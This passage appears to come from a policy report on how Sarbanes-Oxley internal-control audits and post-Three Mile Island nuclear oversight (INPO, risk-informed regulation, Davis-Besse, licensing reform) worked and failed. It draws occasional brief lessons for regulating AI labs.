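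Congress passed the act in July 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Both had published badly false accounts, and the same firm, Arthur Andersen, had audited them. Four of the act's provisions matter most here:

- Section 302 makes the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify that the company's filings contain no material misstatements. They must also certify that they have evaluated its controls and told the board's audit committee about serious flaws.
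- Section 404(a) makes managers assess the controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result.
- Section 404(b) makes the company's outside auditor give an opinion on those controls.
- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and disciplines them. Before 2002, auditors largely regulated themselves.

A 1977 law already required companies to have adequate financial controls, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not tell them to change those controls. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) points out that a company can keep a control its auditor considers seriously weak, as long as it discloses the weakness. Congress relied on investors and the threat of lawsuits to push companies to fix such weaknesses.

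Requiring companies to disclose serious weaknesses in their financial controls worked fairly well, judging by the more than 120 studies that Coates and Srinivasan review. Share prices fell by about 1% on average when companies disclosed a serious weakness, and the companies' cost of raising equity rose, then fell after they fixed the problem. Of 733 companies that disclosed such a weakness in the three years to 2006, 59% had fixed it by the end of the first year. But 30% were still disclosing the same weakness after three years, so embarrassment was evidently not enough to make some managers fix it.

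### How one control becomes a public admission

Suppose a manufacturer counts a sale as revenue only after someone in finance has checked the signed contract and approved the entry. Without this control, a salesperson about to miss a quarterly target could record a sale the customer had not yet agreed to.

*Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes the company's duty as documenting, testing and assessing its procedures. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer first writes down who approves sales, what that person must read, what record they leave, and which error the step should prevent. Staff then sample 40 sales and look for an approval dated before each entry. Six sales have none, and a salesperson approved two others. Staff also find that the finance department has only one qualified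 accountant, who was away in the last week of the quarter.

Managers then have to judge how much damage the flaw could do. If someone compares every sale with the shipping records before the company publishes its accounts, a false sale would probably be caught anyway, and the flaw is minor. If nothing else would catch it and the sales are large, the company has a material weakness, meaning a flaw that could let a large error in the accounts go unnoticed. The company must then report that its controls are ineffective, even if no error has occurred, and an auditor who reaches the same conclusion must issue an adverse opinion.

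An auditor can easily test a control badly, for example by checking off 40 signatures without learning whether the accountant read any of the contracts. To find out whether the control works, the auditor has to ask what the accountant looked at and whether they have ever rejected a sale.

Companies may need more than better paperwork to fix weak financial controls. In the Act's early years, they often blamed their weaknesses on a shortage of qualified accounting staff. Studies that Coates and Srinivasan review found that companies tended to hire better-qualified finance chiefs when they fixed their controls. At those companies, a paperwork requirement led to a real increase in capacity.

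### The 2004 audit standard and its replacement

The PCAOB's first standard for auditing controls, adopted in 2004, produced a great deal of checking. Auditors carried out elaborate "walk-throughs", tracing transactions through a company's systems step by step, and often duplicated work that they or the company had already done. Critics complained so loudly that the PCAOB used its 2006 inspections to examine how efficient these audits were. Its inspectors largely agreed with the critics, according to DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*

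Under the replacement, Auditing Standard No. 5 (2007), auditors should start with the accounts where a large error is most likely and with controls that affect the whole company, then decide which individual controls to test. At the manufacturer, an auditor would closely examine large sales booked in the last days of a quarter and spend little time on petty cash. Auditors can also combine the audit of controls with the audit of the accounts, rely more on other people's work, and do less at small, simple companies.

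Regulators had not foreseen the cost of the first version. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American stock markets, estimated that management's part would cost $91,000 per company, but it lacked the information to estimate the auditor's part. One consultancy found that companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American firms, spent an average of $5.9 million in the first year. Costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year, before the standard changed, because companies and auditors were learning. Surveys after 2007 show a further drop of about 25%. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying their auditors an average of $350,000 for work on controls, about 30% of their total audit fees.

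These surveys covered different companies, and managers who dislike a rule have reason to exaggerate its cost. Audit fees are better evidence that the new standard redirected effort. Coates and Srinivasan cite research that found fees fell on average after 2007 and more closely matched each client's risk of fraud. The change helped small companies less than its designers intended. *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012) found that small companies still paid proportionately more than large ones.

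Companies' opinions of section 404 were lukewarm but improving. In an SEC survey of about 2,900 companies in the winter of 2008–09, 19% said its benefits exceeded its costs for years completed after the 2007 reforms, and another 20% said they were equal. Among companies reporting on a year still in progress, 26% saw a net benefit.

### What happened when regulators inspected the auditors

Auditors may have become too lenient under the new standard. The share of companies whose auditors issued an adverse opinion on controls fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Companies had presumably fixed many weaknesses, but the SEC suspected that auditors were also missing some. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

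PCAOB inspectors found inadequate tests of controls in 17% of the audits that DeFond and Lennox studied. In 2%, they found that the auditor had misjudged how serious a known weakness was. The inspectors do not choose audits at random, so these figures do not show how common bad audits were overall.

DeFond and Lennox then tested whether auditors changed after the criticism by comparing each audit firm with itself over time, using its clients' reports for 2010 to 2013. The chance that a given client afterwards received an adverse opinion was 2.0% if its audit firm had few criticised audits (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% if the firm had many (the 90th percentile).

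DeFond and Lennox give three reasons to doubt that the rise in adverse opinions came from nervous auditors who tested no more carefully than before. The extra adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts turned out to contain material misstatements. Audit fees also rose, at least at the larger audit firms, which suggests that auditors did more work. And inspectors judged the evidence behind an opinion rather than the opinion itself, so an auditor could not satisfy them just by being harsher.

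The effect of inspections on auditors is probably the best answer to the charge that the whole system is box-ticking. Audit firms already had to follow the standard and had manuals for doing so, but they tested controls more carefully after inspectors read their working papers and published the failures. Inspection also seems to have driven out some poor auditors. In a study that Coates and Srinivasan review, roughly half of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the act, and those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed.

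McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, who described their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019, studied companies near the exemption threshold, with publicly held shares worth between $25 million and $125 million. Companies subject to the audit of controls paid about 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones. The difference shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about its early level from 2011, after the regulator's inspectors had changed their focus. Some of these companies' savings after the 2007 standard may therefore have come from less careful audits.

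### What the exemption for small companies reveals

The cutoff for the rules was $75 million of public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies just above and just below that line are much alike, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the rules. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares the two groups in 2004, when companies above the line had to comply with all of section 404 and those below it with none of it yet.

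The rules raised audit fees by 86%, or roughly $528,000 for the average company in the comparison, which was worth about $135 million. Companies that had to comply also reported their earnings more conservatively. They had lower accruals (income and expenses recorded before any cash changes hands), which managers can use to make results look better. On balance, though, Iliev found that section 404 reduced the market value of small companies, and shares in exempt companies rose when the SEC extended their deadline. His results cover the first, most expensive year and provide little evidence about large companies.

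Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that the exemption gave some companies an incentive to stay below the threshold, and that they did so. This is a drawback of any threshold, and it makes companies on the two sides slightly less comparable.

From 2007, small companies had to publish their own assessment of their financial controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million from needing an auditor's opinion on those controls, as GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) explains. Congress later exempted most newly listed companies from the auditor's opinion for up to five years, and in 2019 the SEC discussed exempting more small companies.

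*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates what companies saved and lost by not having an auditor review their internal controls. It measured the savings by comparing the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies, according to freewritings.law (2018). Exempt companies saved $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls were effective and left the problems unfixed, which cost them an estimated $719 million in lower operating performance. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the bad news, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

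The last figure differs from the other losses because investors who sold early gained at the expense of those who bought. Even without it, the operating losses were almost twice the savings. However, only a minority of companies bore those losses, while all the exempt companies saved on fees. The estimate also depends on identifying companies with undisclosed weaknesses, which is hard to do from outside.

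McCallen and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that the auditor's opinion on controls made companies' accounts more reliable, or that the weaknesses companies disclosed under it were better predictors of later corrections. In *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*, a study of companies worth less than $150 million, the likelihood of material misstatements fell more at companies that had just begun to assess their own controls than at slightly larger ones whose controls were already audited. The companies new to assessment may have had more left to fix, but they improved without an auditor's opinion on controls.

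These results are more consistent than they first appear, because they come from different comparisons. Iliev compared companies under the full rules with companies under none of them. After 2007 the exempt companies were assessing themselves, so later comparisons measure only what the auditor adds. Self-assessment seems to have produced part of the benefit at a much lower cost. It is uncertain whether the auditor's opinion was worth the extra money for the smallest companies.

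### Whether better controls improved the business

Accurate records can be useful for running a company as well as for reporting to investors. A retailer that doesn't know what is in its warehouse will order too much of some goods and too little of others. Feng, Li and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting affect a Firm's Operations?* by comparing companies that had material weaknesses in how they tracked inventory with companies that had effective controls. The companies with weaknesses sold through their stock more slowly and more often reported that some of it had lost value. After they fixed the weakness, their stock moved faster, and their sales, gross profit and operating cash flow increased.

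Kim and Goh's *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency* found a similar pattern across companies' operations. Companies that disclosed material weaknesses had been less efficient than others for years beforehand, and the gap disappeared once they fixed the problems. A new and more competent manager might improve both the controls and the business, so neither study quite proves that better controls caused the improvement. The link is more convincing for inventory, because the weakness and the improvement are in the same part of the company.

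*Does the Presence of an Internal Control Audit Affect Firm Operational Efficiency?* adds some support for outside audits. It compares small companies that had an outside audit of their controls with those that had only management's report. The audited companies ran more efficiently, even after the researchers accounted for how strong the controls were.

Coglianese and Lazer would predict this when a planning duty makes managers look for problems the company would benefit from fixing anyway. It is less encouraging for dangers that fall mainly on other people, because a company keeps the profit from fixing its inventory records but would get less of the benefit from reducing those dangers.

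The rules also had drawbacks besides the expense of compliance. Some researchers found that American companies invested less and took fewer risks after 2002 than companies in Britain and Canada. But the decline began by 1999, and a later study cited by Coates and Srinivasan found a similar decline at small companies exempt from section 404. Directors interviewed for another study worried that compliance was taking attention away from proper risk management.

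### The weaknesses that companies kept quiet about

A control report is most useful when it warns of weak controls before anyone has found an error in the accounts. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) measured how often this happened at companies that had clearly had weak controls when they published accounts they later had to correct. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports accompanying those accounts. The rest, and their auditors, had said the controls were effective. The share that disclosed a weakness declined over time.

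Companies were less likely to admit the problem if they were larger, needed to raise money, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to admit it if their auditor had put in more effort, or if they had recently changed managers or auditors, since new people have less reason to defend old mistakes.

The sample makes the system look worse than it was. A company that found a weakness early and fixed it might never have had to correct its accounts, in which case Rice and Weber would not have counted it. Still, the result is evidence against treating a clean report as proof of good controls. Larry Ribstein, a law professor and longtime critic of the act, emphasized the result. In *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting* (2011), he pointed to MF Global, a brokerage that had just collapsed with customers' cash missing, and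 to the many fraud suits at companies where executives and auditors had signed off on the controls.

A later study by Rice, Weber and Wu helps to explain this lack of warning. According to the American Accounting Association, they examined 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, while another 314 acknowledged weak controls only when they made the correction. So about 30% of the companies that acknowledged a weakness did so before the correction, close to the earlier figure.

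Coates and Srinivasan report that the companies that had given a warning were more likely than those that had not to face class-action lawsuits and SEC sanctions, and to lose their managers and auditors. Rice and her colleagues suggest that managers who had reported nothing could plausibly say they had not known. A law that punishes honest admissions more than silence gives companies good reason not to look too closely for problems. AI labs could face the same incentive if prosecutors rely mainly on what labs write about themselves.

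### No proven effect on major fraud

Congress passed the act to prevent another Enron, but nobody has shown that it did. Before it passed, accountants doubted that controls could stop a dishonest chief executive. The accountant who approves sales at the manufacturer can refuse a salesperson, but will find it much harder to refuse the boss. An executive who recruits a few colleagues can also get around almost any procedure.

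*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) linked weak controls to fraud by top managers. The study matched companies whose auditors reported material weaknesses between 2004 and 2007 with similar companies that had none. Such fraud later came to light at 2.49% of the companies with weaknesses and 0.92% of the others. The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that disclosing a weakness had prompted investigators to look for fraud, for instance by leaving out cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness.

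The link between control weaknesses and fraud came entirely from company-level weaknesses, such as a poor internal audit department or too little accounting expertise. Narrow controls, such as the approval of sales, had almost nothing to do with it, and the weakness concerned the same account or process as the fraud in only five cases. People who understand the accounts and can challenge management seem to make fraud harder wherever it might occur, which also supports the 2007 decision to start audits with company-level controls.

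This evidence shows that companies with such weaknesses had more fraud, but not that the act reduced fraud overall. Coates and Srinivasan found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to improve after 2002, but the evidence that the act caused this is weak. The act applied to all large companies at once, so researchers have no comparable group without it, and stock exchanges tightened their own rules at about the same time. Companies also shifted some of their manipulation from accruals to real decisions, such as cutting spending to reach an earnings target, which an auditor can hardly call an error.

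Auditors became better at finding fraud, and their share of detected cases rose from 6% to 24%. But most manipulation may still go undetected. One study from after the act estimated that managers who misstated earnings had a 9% chance of being caught. Auditors mostly performed poorly in the financial crisis. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, received a clean audit report on 28 January 2008 and failed on 14 March. A court-appointed examiner concluded that the auditor of Lehman Brothers, another bank, had known about transactions that made the bank's debts look smaller and had not questioned them.

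### The regulator since 2025

The PCAOB is now much weaker than it was in the period DeFond and Lennox studied. The House of Representatives voted to abolish it in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Fines in the PCAOB's auditing cases fell by half in 2025 to $17.6 million, although JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* notes that this was still above the average for the previous five years.

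Audit firms' results have improved in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB calls an audit deficient when the auditor did not have enough evidence for an opinion on the accounts or the controls. Across all the firms it inspected, it reported a deficiency rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients make up about 80% of the American stock market by value, the rate was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

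The audit firms may really have improved, since their results were already getting better before the new board arrived. But the rate fell far more steeply in 2025 than the earlier trend, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog article puts the odds that chance explains the drop at about 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study of the reasons when the rate fell the year before, but offered no explanation in 2026. Audit firms can privately challenge a draft report, and the article suggests that the board or the SEC removed some findings, though it calls this speculation. Because the process is confidential, investors cannot tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

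The industry thinks people read too much into these rates. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, points out that a deficient audit does not mean the accounts were wrong, and that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a correction. That is a fair point about the accounts, but it is weaker evidence that the auditors would have caught a serious error, which is what investors pay for.

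In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The new board also plans to overhaul inspections and look at each firm's overall system of quality control (Accounting Today, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). If inspectors read fewer individual audits as a result, they will learn more about the procedures that audit firms have adopted and less about whether auditors follow them.

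## Nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies to design their own financial controls, whereas in the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued detailed technical rules for American nuclear power plants and inspected plants for compliance. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down despite these rules, and the official inquiry put some of the blame on them. Over the next two decades, the industry tried to go beyond compliance through peer review, and the NRC by estimating risk.

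### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Another instrument falsely indicated that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Some radioactive gas escaped, but according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the accident injured nobody and gave local residents no detectable dose above background levels.

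President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. It blamed the operators, the company's managers and the NRC.

Engineers had thoroughly studied the worst possible equipment failure. Their main example was a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water. Such a break leaves no time for people to act, so designers made the response automatic. Many then assumed that if a plant could survive a large break, smaller ones needed little analysis. But a small leak can develop slowly, and the outcome may depend on whether the operators understand what is happening. Combinations of small failures are also much more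 likely than a large break. The failures at Three Mile Island were less dramatic than the ones engineers had analysed, and they confused the operators.

The operators' training had met the NRC's requirements, but TIME's *Energy* reported that the commission called them "shallow" and inadequate for responding to the accident.

The Kemeny Commission thought this was part of a wider problem. The rules had become so complex that companies, their suppliers and the NRC needed immense effort just to ensure compliance. "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety," it wrote, warning that rules this voluminous could make plants less safe. After years without harm to any member of the public, people had also become convinced that the plants were safe enough.

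The industry had also missed warnings. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that the same kind of valve had failed eleven times before, but companies had not shared the experience. One of those failures happened in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that had a much worse problem 25 years later.

A defender of detailed rules could argue that a better training standard would have prepared the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island partly agreed, since it wanted the regulator to prescribe strict standards. But people who equate compliance with safety have little reason to look for flaws in the standards they follow, so the commission recommended that the industry also set and police its own standards of excellence.

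The NRC first responded with new requirements. Its 1980 action plan contained well over a hundred items, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a period of more regulation and greater enforcement. Adding requirements was an odd response to a preoccupation with regulations, but some of the items dealt directly with what had gone wrong. For example, plants had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was really open, and had to make their control rooms easier to understand. Other proposals aimed at safety in general and had little to do with weaknesses the accident had revealed.

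### How INPO rates plants

In December 1979, two months after the commission's report, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that inspects and rates every American nuclear plant. Its members had a selfish reason to cooperate, since another meltdown anywhere could have ended the whole industry. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, Joseph Rees describes companies uniting against the threat from unsafe operators among them.

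The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in about 2010. Every two years, a team of roughly 20 people spent two weeks at each site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how staff found and corrected problems. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other companies for that inspection only. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

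INPO then graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear companies and read out every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of plants received a 1, and INPO congratulated them at a dinner afterwards, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award.

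Poor grades were expensive as well as embarrassing, because the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, could read the grades and charged well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none ever tried. INPO also matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the staff they were inspecting, which government inspectors often don't.

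The case that made INPO's reputation also shows how much it relied on the government. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. When the company submitted a plan to reopen, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and this peer pressure helped to remove several top executives.

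INPO keeps its assessments and grades within the industry, although it meets the NRC regularly and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Confidentiality may make staff more candid, but outsiders have to trust the industry's judgement of itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes found INPO's inspections too lenient and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. The blogger Devanney, a very different critic, calls INPO "paperwork obsessed", although it was set up to get beyond compliance, and thinks it ignores the cost of what it demands.

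The secrecy mattered more because the NRC had largely left the quality of management to INPO. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts that researchers began developing a way for the regulator to evaluate management in 1982. The demand for numbers and statistical correlations prevented a standard, and companies resisted intrusive inspections. In the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to the industry's own efforts. This left managers answering mainly to other managers in the industry, although the Kemeny Commission had considered people the weakest part of the system.

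### Deciding which rules matter

The NRC found numbers easier to use for equipment. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood of an accident from what could go wrong at a plant and how likely each safeguard is to fail. A 1975 government study used the method and found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than large pipe breaks. Regulators made little use of the study before Three Mile Island, which was the kind of accident it had described.

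The usual measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage a reactor's core. For each sequence of events, an analyst multiplies how often the first failure happens by the chance that the response to it also fails. The analyst then adds the results to get the figure for the plant.

Suppose the NRC is considering two requirements, one to improve backup cooling for a large pipe break and the other to train operators to recognise a stuck valve. Each would halve the chance that a plant's response fails (an invented figure).

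| | Backup cooling for a large pipe break | Training for a stuck valve |
|---|---|---|
| First failure happens | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| Chance that the response fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Core damage frequency now | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Core damage frequency with the requirement | 1 in 20 million per year | 1 in 200,000 per year |

The training removes 100 times as much risk, even though a large pipe break sounds more frightening and plants are worse at responding to it. An inspector with only a rulebook might treat lapses in the two as equally serious.

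The ranking depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and the chance of human error is especially hard to estimate. If operators actually mishandled the valve only once in 100,000 times, the two requirements would be equally valuable. The total also leaves out accidents nobody has thought of. Still, reactor operators have decades of data on valves and pumps, while AI labs have no comparable estimates.

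Risk-informed regulation uses such estimates to decide which requirements deserve attention. The NRC adopted it gradually. Its maintenance rule, issued in 1991 and enforced from 1996, requires companies to set goals for how well important equipment should work, monitor the results, and act when equipment falls short. The rule does not prescribe how to maintain a pump, so it resembles what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, but with a measurable result. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed itself to using risk assessment in all its work as far as the methods and data allowed. Risk assessment would supplement the older engineering rules and could justify relaxing those that did little for safety.

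The Reactor Oversight Process followed in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the NRC combines its inspectors' findings with data that plants report, such as equipment failures and unplanned changes in power. The NRC rates each item green, white, yellow or red by its effect on safety. A violation with little effect may bring no formal penalty, but the plant still has to fix it.

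The reason was practical, since a plant typically produces several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, and inspectors cannot follow up on all of them. The new process could also give good early warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) praised how it worked at Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, where the NRC issued more and more warnings until the owner reversed a decline in safety.

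### Fewer emergencies, for uncertain reasons

American plants became safer by most available measures. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the early years and a collective radiation accident rate about one-sixth of its 1980s level. The NRC also recorded fewer events it considered significant. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island. It also points out that emergency shutdowns put extreme stress on equipment and so raise the risk of something worse, which makes them a useful measure of safety.

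The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because so much changed at once. The new requirements, INPO and risk assessment reached every plant, so researchers have no comparison group. GAO reports that the NRC partly credited more than 25 years of operating experience.

From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors and at those the utilities kept. It found that safety improved after a sale, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. The sold plants had fewer emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, even though they produced more electricity.

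Hausman suggests that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because a shutdown cost them a lot of profit. Regulated utilities, by contrast, could usually pass their costs on to customers. If this is right, safety improved partly because it was profitable, and not only because of the NRC's rules. But the explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman also warns that the owners' incentives are too weak on their own, because the law limits their liability for a catastrophe.

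The result may not be reliable. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such studies and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they excluded 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It is doubtful that the sales made plants safer, though there is still little sign that they made them less safe.

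### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had looked excellent the year before. It ran at 99.7% of its capacity in 2001 and completed a 500-day run that October, according to Kadak's *Operational Reactor Safety* (2008). The NRC had rated it green on everything since the new oversight process began.

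GAO found that cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes for at least four years. The water contained boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction, and the acid had eaten through six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining was left to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. By the NRC's preliminary estimate, the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

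Inspectors had seen several signs of the leak:

- The amount of water escaping from unidentified places had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon, so it did not pursue the increase.
- Workers had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that they had seldom needed cleaning. The company made it a routine task.
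- Filters on the radiation monitors usually lasted a month, but acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times in four years. The filters also collected rust, which must have come from steel somewhere.
- In 2000 a company official said he showed an inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them important at the time.

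The leak rate is the clearest example of equating compliance with safety. A plant was losing three or four times as much water as before, and nobody knew where it was coming from, but the rate was under the limit. The water was leaking from the reactor vessel, where the NRC prohibited any leak, so the plant was breaking a rule that nobody realised applied.

The new oversight process probably made the signs easier to miss. From 2000, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, and their reports stopped mentioning the leak. The old process had not done much better. In 1999 inspectors wrote about the clogged filters and called them a "distraction to plant personnel". The NRC also inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, which reduced the chance that anyone would discover this judgment was wrong.

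Outside reviewers did not offer a different view of Davis-Besse. In 1994, after Public Citizen pointed out apparent differences between the NRC's and INPO's ratings, the NRC replied that its view of the plant was in "substantial agreement" with INPO's. Kadak's lecture lists INPO, the NRC and the owner among those that failed.

Risk assessment also played a part in keeping the reactor running. After another plant found dangerous cracks in 2001, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect the tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it shut down for refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency then used a risk estimate to justify a compromise date in mid-February. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that its usefulness was questionable. The estimate also understated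 the danger, yet it was still above the level the NRC normally accepted.

NRC staff had predicted the cracked tubes fairly well. They did not expect the hole, even though the agency had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and two other plants had found serious corrosion on their reactor lids in 1987. An internal task force, whose findings are summarised in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, concluded that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on this experience.

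The NRC later found that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety. Mainly because of the cost, the company had delayed for more than a decade a modification that would have let workers inspect the lid properly. In 2000 it restarted the reactor before workers had removed all the acid, but recorded the cleaning as complete. The two-year shutdown and repairs cost about $640 million. The risk of such a loss gave the company a far stronger incentive to prevent damage than any likely fine, but only if it knew about the danger. Until then, wanting to avoid shutdowns gave it a reason to postpone the inspection that would have revealed the hole.

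The NRC accepted 49 of its task force's 51 recommendations and required yearly independent reviews of the plant's safety culture. But it rejected GAO's advice to look for early signs of decline in how companies run their plants, arguing that this would involve it in management. It had taken much the same position in the 1980s.

### How licensing rewards documents

Before a company can run a reactor, it has to persuade the NRC that the design is safe. Under the older licensing rules, it does this largely by showing that the design meets each requirement. The NRC wrote many of these requirements for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a different design has to ask for exemptions or explain why a rule does not apply. These explanations make applications longer. NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted about 12,000 pages and said it gave the NRC's reviewers access to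 two million more.

The people involved have good reasons to keep adding pages. A reviewer may be blamed for approving a flawed design but risks very little by asking for another analysis. The applicant pays for the delay and much of the review, since industry fees supply most of the NRC's budget. The applicant also learns to answer each question narrowly and avoid raising new ones. Everyone can do this conscientiously without anyone forming a judgement about the plant as a whole.

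Long reviews may still catch real problems. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even with many statistical controls. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as builders using the extra time to improve their plants, but it is a reason not to assume that slow reviews only cause delay.

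### Licensing reform from 2024 to 2026

Congress and the White House have both pushed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to license reactors more efficiently and to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300 required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules (quoted in K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026) and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

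In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for many kinds of reactor that originated in a 2019 law. It is less prescriptive than the older rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants rely more on risk assessment to show that a design is safe, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* advises them to start their risk assessments and safety cases early. They will still write a great deal, but a safety case at least has to argue that the whole plant is safe. The NRC published nine guidance documents with the rule, and applicants could in time treat these as another list to satisfy.

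A broader, 553-page proposal followed in July. It may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

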